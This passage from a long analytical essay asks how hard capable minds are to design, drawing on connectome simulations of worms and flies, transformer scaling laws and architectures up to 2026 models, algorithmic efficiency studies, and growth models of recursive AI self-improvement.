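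The missing data may be small. If each of the worm's 2,708 distinct connections has one strength and each of its 302 neurons has twenty other settings, at 10 bits per value, the total is about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, which might fit on a few pages of text. The number of settings is a guess, and including chemical signals would add more. Biologists have gone forty years without obtaining these data because they are so hard to measure.

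### Virtual flies

In 2024 Philip Shiu, Kristin Scott and colleagues published a working model of the fruit fly's whole brain. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains how much of the model rests on measurement. The connectome supplies only the connections and the number of synapses in each. Software predicted from microscope images which chemical each synapse uses, and so whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. The model gives every neuron the same threshold and response time, because nobody can measure these for every cell.

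When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger this movement. Tests on live flies confirmed some of these predictions but not others. Asterisk does not count the model as a full simulation and points out that a model based only on a fixed connectome can't learn.

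In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and feeds. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the fly works, credits earlier research and calls the result "still very much a work-in-progress". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* notes that the brain model was based on Shiu's, and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body.

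Two weeks later, another team showed how misleading such a video can be, as The Transmitter recounts in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues connected the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body. The worm network received signals from the body, and a separate artificial network learned by trial and error to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly still walked very realistically.

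Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly controlled by a network that learned to copy the movements of real flies. The virtual fly does not use a connectome.

| Virtual fly | Wiring | How signals become movement | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia | None | A network trained on real flies' movements | Walks and flies |
| Digital sphinx | Roundworm's | A network trained by trial and error | Walks |
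| Eon Systems | Fruit fly's | A link that Eon explained but had not released in March 2026 | Walks, cleans itself, feeds |

A virtual fly can learn to walk with the right connectome, the wrong one or none, so its walking is no evidence that the model works like a fly's brain. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to reproduce a particular animal, but it is encouraging for an engineer who only wants a machine that walks, because training was enough to produce walking without an understanding of the fly's circuits.

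### Explaining a circuit and reproducing what it does

Steven Byrnes makes a general argument of this kind in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He grants that brains probably do some useful things in ways nobody will be able to explain in practice, and compares them with a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996. Thompson used a reprogrammable chip and selected the circuits that best distinguished two tones. The winning circuit used only 37 logic gates, seemingly too few for the task. It behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and did not use all its transistors as on-off switches. In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained part of the circuit but not how it kept time.

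The circuit's design was short and fairly easy to find. About 1,800 bits configured the part of the chip that Thompson used. The search took about 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, or 250,000 trials, and didn't require anyone to understand the circuit.

Byrnes's biological example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. Biologists have mapped its full wiring and studied it for decades, but according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, they still can't fully explain it. Byrnes admits he has not checked this claim. Boyden and Körding describe research on the same circuit as a success that revealed general principles, some of which also hold in mammals. The two accounts are compatible, because researchers can learn general principles from a circuit without explaining everything it does.

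Byrnes emphasizes that the circuit's function is simple, even though its mechanism is not. It produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. He argues that an animal survives by exploiting regularities in its environment, so anything useful about a circuit should be explainable in terms of those regularities, and people should be able to write a program that does the same thing. But the one-line program omits the crab circuit's ability to keep its rhythm coordinated as the water warms and cools, which a simple oscillator doesn't need to do. An engineer has to decide which parts of a circuit's behaviour matter, and may get that wrong.

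Byrnes is most confident about the cortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning to predict and act, and much less confident about the brain stem and hypothalamus. An instinct there might survive because it helps in 500 situations and harms in 499, with no tidy reason for its exact form. The same could be true of every detail of a worm's neurons. Byrnes therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities to aim for, whereas a full account of the worm must cover everything evolution shaped it to do.

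Byrnes also points to simple mathematical questions that nobody could answer, such as how much a very simple computer with five internal states can write before it stops. Mathematicians answered that question in 2024, so explaining something that seems inexplicable may only require better tools.

Byrnes's argument removes the main support for premise 3 but doesn't show that a capable mind is easy to design. An engineer can test a design against a target such as "can invent new technology", but the target doesn't specify what to build. Byrnes believes that people already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence, but he calls this a gut feeling without much justification.

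### Understanding the recipe instead of the result

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) also distinguishes the recipe for a network from what the network knows after training. The recipe consists of the architecture, the learning rule and the goal of training. It is easy to pass on, since fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network's knowledge is spread over millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could describe these briefly enough for another person to rebuild the network without training it.

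A hundred lines of code, at 40 characters each, take up about 4 kilobytes, while ten million weights of 4 bytes each take up 40 megabytes, or 10,000 times as much. This comparison leaves out the existing software and training data that the code relies on. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that brains may be similar, in that the rules of development and learning are much easier to understand than the adult circuits they produce.

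The worm C. elegans may be a poor guide to larger brains. Its wiring has so little repetition that rules describing it would hardly be shorter than a list of its connections, and much of its behaviour comes from inherited circuits. The mammalian cortex has far more repeated structure and learns far more. Explaining the worm neuron by neuron may therefore be harder, relative to its size, than finding the rules that build a cortex.

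In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador ask what program a single cell could run to build itself into a brain, if the program must fit in about a gigabyte and finish within a year or so. These limits rule out a list of every synapse, as well as axons that search blindly for their targets, which would be too slow. They find that the remaining solutions resemble what real embryos do, and conclude that people may be able to recover the brain's design by asking how a genome must specify it, without taking the brain apart.

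Other neuroscientists are training large networks to predict how brains respond. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that the field is divided over whether such models will help explain brains. On Lillicrap and Kording's account, the models risk replacing one hard-to-understand trained network with another. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, are more hopeful and expect AI to help redefine "understanding" in terms of function.

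### Whether the learning rule depends on the details

One objection is that the recipe for a capable mind may depend on circuit details that nobody understands yet. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* lists such objections to argue against them. Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. Brains may use something closer to Hebbian learning, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. A description of the brain's wiring and synaptic strengths may also be too coarse to capture what its neurons do.

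Evidence suggests that neurons are complicated. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers of units. Quanta Magazine reports that many different molecules control the brain's circuits, and that neurons release them at precise times. If some of these molecules determine when synapses change, a learning rule that ignores them could fail badly. The worm's dependence on tyramine shows that leaving out one chemical can ruin a behaviour, but not that it would ruin learning.

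Complicated neurons would make a brain take a lot of computation to simulate, but they don't require a long description of its design, because a designer can describe each kind of neuron once and then copy it. The complexity of neurons is a stronger objection when the question is how hard the design is to find. A learning rule can be short and still depend on a fact that is visible only in the chemistry of a synapse, and people who work from general principles could miss that fact for decades.

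Byrnes concedes part of this in a comment under his essay. He thinks the cortex also needs guidance from other parts of the brain, for example to mark human speech as worth attending to, and he expects these parts to be harder to understand. He doubts that AI developers need to understand all of them.

The reply also works only if the brain's learning rule is much better than the alternatives. Engineers have already built capable AI without a theory of the brain, so the details of how the brain works can matter only for abilities that such systems still lack.

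### The worm as evidence about design

The history of worm simulation supports Allen and Greaves's view of copying brains. Forty years after the first map of the worm's wiring, nobody has a working simulation of the worm, much as their comparison with the bird would suggest. Cannon hoped that scanning could replace understanding, but so far it has not done so even for the worm, the smallest case available.

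Biologists have not yet managed to reverse-engineer the worm's brain. This is evidence that brains are hard to reverse-engineer, but much weaker evidence that capable minds are hard to design. It would support the second claim only if biologists would probably have succeeded by now had minds been easy to design. But even then, they would have had to measure thousands of connections in a living animal a millimetre long, and until recently they lacked the instruments. Engineers do not face this obstacle, because they can choose the strengths of the connections or let training set them.

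A system that was fairly easy to design can still be hard to reverse-engineer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip that ran three video games. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, and a small team designed it in roughly a year in the 1970s. When Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped *Donkey Kong* but neither of the other games. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, but no transistor in the chip is. The methods revealed little about how the chip processes information, even though the researchers had perfect access to every part.

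Researchers could learn more about design from the worm if they could measure all its connections and then test whether a model built from those measurements learns. If the model moved correctly but could not learn to ignore repeated taps, that would suggest that even simple learning depends on details the measurements had missed. Haspel and colleagues do not plan to reproduce learning, because it takes longer than their recordings, which last a few minutes.

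## How artificial networks gained capability

Engineers specify an artificial network's design before training it, so nobody has to work it out afterwards. When a developer publishes the design, we can compare the network's structure and number of parts with its test scores. The best record comes from large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They have improved greatly since 2019 while remaining recognisably the same kind of network.

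### The size of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes them in two steps.

The first step is attention. Every token's list produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and mixes in their values, giving the best matches the most weight. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention can carry information from "keys" forward to "cabinet", where the model should predict "are" rather than "is". The second step, called feedforward, works on each token separately. It expands the list to four times its length and shrinks it again.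 After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

The number of weights follows from this description. Queries, keys and values each need a square grid of width × width weights, and a fourth grid combines the results. The feedforward step has two grids of width × 4 width. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 times the width squared in each layer, so

weights ≈ 12 × layers × width²

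Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The formula leaves out the embeddings, a table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues found clearer trends without them, and *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that leaving them out also gives better forecasts for larger models.

| | Small GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
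| Layers | 12 | 96 |
| Width | 768 | 12,288 |
| Weights by the formula | 85 million | 174 billion |
| Weights with embeddings | 124 million | 175 billion |

GPT-3 has 96 layers, up from 12, and a width of 12,288, up from 768, so the formula gives it 8 × 16² = 2,048 times as many weights. Writing the two settings in binary takes 21 digits instead of 14, so the plan grew by seven bits. A few other settings also changed, such as the learning rate, and some of GPT-3's attention is limited to nearby tokens. Otherwise, GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

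### What the extra weights bought

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. When data and computing power were plentiful, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of weights raised to the power 0.076. Each doubling of the weights cut the loss by about 5%, so eleven doublings, a 2,048-fold increase, would cut it by about 44%.

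Adding weights brings steeply diminishing returns. By the same formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights, and by a similar law for computing power, it takes about a million times as much computation. But it adds only about a dozen binary digits to the description of the architecture. The network's shape mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of weights.

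A lower loss is only useful if it brings other abilities. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, on the same amount of text. In one test, the models had to predict the last word of a passage, which required using the whole passage. Adding a few solved examples before the question lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 percentage points but raised that of the largest, GPT-3, by ten, to 86%. Enlarging the same design thus made learning from examples in the prompt useful, without any new part for it.

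GPT-2 and GPT-3 are far behind the best models, and researchers have since corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide computing power between weights and data. The scaling laws also describe average prediction error over text, so we can't use them to predict when a particular skill will appear.

### What changed in published designs

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained weights, along with its design. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2025) compared the main open-weight designs and found that models from 2024 and 2025 were surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2. His *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 102 designs by September 2026, from a version of GPT-2 to Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

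The largest change is the mixture of experts. It replaces a layer's single feedforward step with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model can then hold many more weights without using all of them for each token.

| Model | Released | Experts used per token | Weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | no experts | 175 billion | 175 billion |
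| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 8 of 256, plus 1 always on | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 16 of 896 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 8 of 256, plus 1 always on | 688 billion | 33 billion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 8 of 384 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion |

Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many weights as GPT-3 but uses fewer of them for each token.

Changing one number in the design of a network with experts can add a very large number of weights. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that was scaled up from its predecessor mainly by increasing the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256. An expert in this design usually has three grids of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44 million weights. If every layer but one has experts, adding 64 to each of those 60 layers adds about 169 billion weights, nearly as many as GPT-3 has in total.

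Attention has changed mostly to save memory. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with the length of the text. Some designs let several parallel attention units share one set of keys and values, while others compress the keys and values before storing them. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens. In Kimi K3, three of every four layers use a form of attention that keeps a fixed-size summary, and the fourth uses fuller attention.

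Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls Kimi K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights from the year before, although K3's design looks complicated. The one new component compresses the data that go to the experts. Most of the parts that differ from a standard transformer save memory or computation. One exception lets layers draw selectively on the output of earlier layers, which improves results slightly and adds about 4% to the cost of training. The design also omits the signals that most transformers use to mark each token's position. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) likewise finds that Moonshot enlarged its design 58-fold without changing how the layers access earlier text.

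A blogger's attempt to trace every step from the small GPT-2 to Kimi K3, which is 22,580 times as large, gives a rough idea of how much design was added. According to 机器之心's *Kimi K3竟是GPT-2的22580倍，博主「肝」48小时发现* (2026), the blogger read Kimi K3's modelling code and eight papers in about 48 hours. GPT-2's basic layer takes about a dozen lines of code, excluding the attention and feedforward routines it calls. Kimi K3's design is clearly longer, perhaps many times longer, but one person can still read it in a few days, though inventing its components took far more work.

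### Reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolding

Much of the recent progress has come from further training after the basic training on text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has the same architecture as the company's earlier model, V3. DeepSeek also reported on an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, while its architecture and number of weights stayed the same.

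This kind of training may also need little outside information. If a grader reports only whether an answer is right, each attempt supplies at most one bit, so ten million attempts supply at most 1.25 megabytes, not counting the problems themselves. The network had already learned most of what it needed from its original training on text, so the grades only had to favour some ways of using that learning over others.

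Developers also surround a model with software, called scaffolding, that lets it run programs, search for information, keep notes and check its own work. Scaffolding can greatly affect a model's performance, as recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show. In this set of interactive puzzles, the player has to discover the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

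The last 30 points of GPT-6.2 Astra's score therefore depended on software around the network. This scaffolding is part of the system's design, so counting only the transformer understates the system's description length. But nobody has compared the length of scaffolding with the scores it produces.

### What the laboratories do not disclose

We can't say how much of the rise from under 1% to 70.3% came from new architecture, because OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-6.2 Astra's design. In 2020 the company published GPT-3's number of layers, width and mix of training texts, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training method and data. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) contrasts open-weight models with Claude and GPT, which people can use only through the companies' own services.

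Even open-weight releases can leave out details of how a model was trained. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out that Moonshot did not say how many chips or tokens it used to train Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report on 16 notable open releases. None came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source.

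Closed models could therefore depend on a complex, unpublished architecture. Their small lead over open models makes this less likely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long before each open release a closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. For several of the best open models, the gap was two to six months. When its weights came out in November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. If closed models needed a far more complex architecture, models with published designs should have taken longer to match their scores.

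There are two reasons for caution. Laboratories may have had better private models well before they released one, and open models may learn partly from the outputs of closed ones (distillation). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) mentions distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weaker results in mathematics and hacking. Distillation would make open models poor evidence of how hard the abilities were to first achieve. It would matter less for the length of the architecture, because the published design must still support the abilities once someone has found them.

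### The case that complexity moved

One objection is that a simple architecture only moves the complexity elsewhere. The finished model includes trillions of weights that nobody wrote, and it depends on an enormous body of text, a training pipeline and some of the most complicated hardware ever made. On this view, comparing GPT-2's few lines of code with Kimi K3's leaves out most of the complexity of both systems.

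The reply is clearly right about the weights. Kimi K3's weights fill a file of about 1.56 terabytes. But the weights are learned, and proponents of step 3 are talking about what a designer has to work out. The weights can also serve as the long program that Legg's theorem requires of a very general predictor, so nobody has to write that program.

Data account for much of the change too. Each of GPT-3's training runs used 300 billion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), a report by Motif Technologies, gives about 12.5 trillion for a model with less than twice as many weights as GPT-3. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 50 terabytes of text. The model's 314 billion weights take up 0.63 terabytes at the usual 16 bits each, about an eightieth as much. A network can thus become very good at predicting text that takes up far more storage than its weights, which counts against step 1 if the text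 is part of what the mind has to match.

Choosing the training text also took design work. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of web pages down to 570 gigabytes and gave more weight to sources they considered better. Laboratories have since added problem sets, graders and text written by other models. The instructions for choosing this material may now be longer than the description of the network, but companies keep them secret, so outsiders can't measure how fast they have grown.

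The training pipeline has also become much more elaborate. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of Kimi K3 takes up 5.56 terabytes, and 腾讯科技 estimates that training requires tens of terabytes, including the working values of each calculation. Moonshot therefore had to split the network across many chips. It wrote a program that determines whether to keep each intermediate result, compress it, move it to slower memory or recompute it later. The company also released a library for communication between experts and fast routines for attention. Even running the finished model takes at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) in the configuration that Mozilla lists.

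Most of this training software exists because the network is large. A single computer with enough memory could in principle carry out the same training with much simpler software, but it would take far too long. Much of the long-distance wiring in a large brain also exists to cope with size. The training software still counts towards design difficulty, because a design that takes centuries to train is useless. The case that complexity moved is therefore much stronger for the work of building a model than for its architecture.

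### How much order the weights contain

The size of a weights file is only an upper limit on the information it contains. Rerunning the training program with the same data and random numbers would reproduce the weights, so their Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than the combined length of the program, the data and the random numbers.

Simple methods can compress networks considerably. Kimi K3's released file uses about 4.5 bits per weight, while training commonly uses 16. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin removed 80 to 90% of the weights from small image-recognition networks, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained them with no loss of accuracy. The genome networks of Shuvaev and colleagues achieved much greater compression, but with some loss of accuracy.

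A network with many weights can also implement a very short rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The size formula gives about 197,000 weights for a network of its width, 128. Its method used sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies, and a mathematician could write it in a few lines. Early in training the network had memorised the examples, and it did badly on new ones until it came to rely on the general method.

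In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) study data that a short program generates, such as numbers labelled prime or not prime. They prove that, among networks that fit enough examples, the one with the shortest description will probably be right about new ones.

The argument relies on short descriptions being few. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ networks have descriptions of up to 1,000 bits. A network that is wrong about a tenth of all cases has a 0.9⁷⁰⁰⁰ chance of fitting 7,000 random examples. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of any such network fitting all the examples is less than one in a billion billion. A network with a million-bit description would need far more examples to justify the same confidence.

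However, ordinary training does not search for the shortest description, so the proof doesn't show how compressible a trained language model is. A short description also requires order in the data. Chatterjee and Sudijono note that many networks can fit pure noise perfectly, and weights that record noise can't have a short description.

Much of what a language model learns is closer to a list of facts than a rule. For example, no formula gives the birthdays of ten thousand people. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and reported in 2024 that the models could store about two bits of such knowledge per weight. This suggests that a model with a wide range of knowledge needs many weights, however well designed its architecture is.

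Small networks do best on tests that require reasoning but little knowledge. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million weights, a small fraction of the number in the small GPT-2. It has only two layers and runs them repeatedly, improving a draft answer each time. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, and 8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, more than many large language models at the time. The best models have since scored much higher, with GPT-6.2 Astra reaching 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

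The small network had one advantage in this comparison: it trained on puzzles of the same kind, including the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. It can't answer a question about history or write a program. A small description and a small network can be enough for one difficult skill, but this success is only weak evidence of how many weights a wide range of skills would need. Size still matters among general models. On the index in the Mozilla report, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below.

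### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Developers also get more from the same amount of computation than they used to. By one much-cited estimate, the improvement between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced it. They swapped older components into a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss.

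Most of the individual changes made training less than twice as efficient. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. It fell further behind the transformer as researchers trained better models. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 2.5. The researchers estimated a factor of 77 at the amounts of computation common in 2017. By contrast, a transformer without any of the later refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

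Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the computation of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain.

| Change | Kind of change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Architecture | 352-fold |
| Better balance between weights and data | Training | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they could account for | Mostly small refinements | about 2.6-fold |

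The factors in the first two rows multiply to about 1,300, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The second row needs no new architecture, since it only corrects the earlier advice to spend most additional computation on more weights and relatively little on more data. The first row, the change from LSTMs to transformers, is hardly a case of greater complexity bringing greater capability, because a transformer works without an LSTM's central step-by-step memory and does not obviously have a longer plan.

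The figures for 2023 are uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the researchers had to extend their curves across several powers of ten and guess how developers had balanced weights and data in the past. Still, a small test couldn't have shown how valuable the transformer would become, which makes this kind of invention hard to find through small experiments.

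According to a second study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), differences in training computation explain 80 to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Over the period it covers, computation at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while techniques shared across the field made that computation 7.5 times as effective. On a logarithmic scale, computation contributed about four-fifths of the combined increase.

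Private techniques matter more for models below the frontier, where they greatly reduce the computation needed to reach a given score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also warns that leading companies may keep new methods to themselves. Both studies rely mostly on models older than OpenAI's recent speed-up in pretraining. Developers' own figures seldom separate the causes of efficiency gains. Moonshot reports on its Kimi blog that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, but this figure combines changes in architecture, training and data.

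In both studies, scale accounts for most of the gain in capability. Architecture also mattered, because the same computation would have achieved much less without the transformer. But architecture's contribution came mainly from that one large change, and years of later refinements added comparatively little.

### Which meanings of complexity grew

The small GPT-2 and Kimi K3 are the ends of a seven-year record for which both designs are public.

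| Meaning of complexity | Small GPT-2 (2019) | Kimi K3 (2026) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 124 million weights | 2.8 trillion weights | 22,580-fold |
| Kinds of part | One kind of layer | Two kinds of attention, a router and experts | A few-fold |
| Description of the architecture | A few pages of code | Code and papers that take days to read | Not measured |
| Room for learned content | 0.25 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight | 1,560 gigabytes as released | About 6,000-fold |

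Capability rose with the number of parts and with learned content. The variety of parts and the length of the architectural plan also rose, but by much less. Even if describing Kimi K3's architecture took a hundred times as much code as describing GPT-2's, that increase would be less than a two-hundredth of the increase in weights, and much of the extra code would be for saving memory and computation. Within the GPT-3 family, where the researchers kept almost everything else the same, the plan hardly grew.

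This is hard to turn into a value of *k* for description length, because no test covers the whole range from GPT-2 to Kimi K3 in units that everyone accepts. The evaluator METR comes close with a scale that rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it completes half the time. METR put GPT-2 at about two seconds. Mozilla's fit to METR's data put the best closed models at 8 to 12 hours in September 2026 and open ones about four months behind. On this scale capability grew more than ten-thousandfold, so a hundredfold increase in the length of the architecture's plan would make *k* about one half. For *k* to reach 1, the plan would have to be more than ten thousand times as long as GPT-2's. Even if GPT-2's plan took only one page, the later plan would take more than ten thousand.

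## What each step has cost

Step 3 concerns the work of finding a design, which people care about mainly because of an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The explosion might end early if each gain takes disproportionately more work than the last.

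### Whether each machine can design a better one

Good's argument needs a premise about how design ability grows, and David Chalmers supplied one, the proportionality thesis, in *The Singularity* (2010). Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can produce a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never quite stop, but together they would leave the machines only about 21% more intelligent than the people who built the first one.

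Chalmers doubted that returns fall so fast, because small differences in human ability seem to make large differences to what people design. He compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing like it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the difference between the two people is small on a scale of general ability but enormous on a scale of inventions, and the argument works only if both are measured on the same scale.

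Ramez Naam took the opposite side in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, recommends both posts but disagrees with them. Hertling compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from factors that nobody knows precisely enough.

Naam is doubtful because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times as much computation for a molecule twice the size. Naam then supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it would then be able to design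 a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The 70% comes from the square root of 2, which is about 1.41, or 70% of 2. But taking the square root gives the right answer only if a team of level 1 builds a machine of level 1, and in Naam's story the team has just built a machine of level 2. If level 1 can build level 2 and difficulty grows with the square of the level, a designer of level *x* can build level 2√*x*. Successive designs run 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approach 4. Each machine is better than its designer, though by less and less. The chart in Naam's second post does start from level 1 building level 2, according to the caption that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, and most of the chart's curves flatten out this way.

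Where they flatten depends heavily on the exponent *k*, which is 2 in Naam's example.

| *k* | First design | Second | Third | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| 1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 |

So even if design is disproportionately hard, with *k* at 1.1, machines can still reach two thousand times the starting team's level.

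Gwern Branwen raises two objections to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. First, an AI would not have to settle for a successor 70% as good, because it could copy itself. Second, Naam's model gives every generation the same amount of computation. Without that restriction, a level 4 machine could build a level 8 machine under squared difficulty by working four times as long or using four times the hardware. Gwern adds that neither Good nor Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, required improvement to go on for ever, as long as it ended somewhere above human intelligence.

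On the Princeton CITP blog, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion. For more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power grew exponentially and the algorithms improved about as fast. If designing machines is like playing chess, then the rate at which intelligence grows may be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time *T* would then grow like *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than a straight line. Felten doesn't claim to know that design is like chess, but he finds it very plausible and thinks the burden of proof lies with people who predict an explosion.

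### Growth when work accumulates

Naam's ceiling exists because each generation starts from scratch with the same budget. Real researchers build on earlier results, so a better model counts all the work done so far. The derivation here is not taken from Naam, Felten or their critics, although economists use equations of the same form. As before, *D* is the total work needed to reach capability *C*:

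*D* = *bC*ᵏ

Here *b* is a constant, and design is disproportionately hard when *k* is above 1. Suppose machines do all the work, at a rate equal to their capability. Work then accumulates at the rate *C*, and by the first equation it also accumulates at *bkC*ᵏ⁻¹ times the growth rate of *C*. Setting the two equal gives

d*C*/d*t* = *C*²⁻ᵏ / (*bk*)

The table starts each case at level 1, growing at a pace that would double it in a year if the pace never changed.

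| *k* | Kind of growth | Level after 1 year | Level after 10 years | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Runaway, infinite after 2 years | 4 | – | 0.71 times |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | 22,000 | the same |
| 1.5 | Quadratic | 2.25 | 36 | 1.41 times |
| 2 | Linear | 2 | 11 | twice |
| 3 | Slowing | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4 times |

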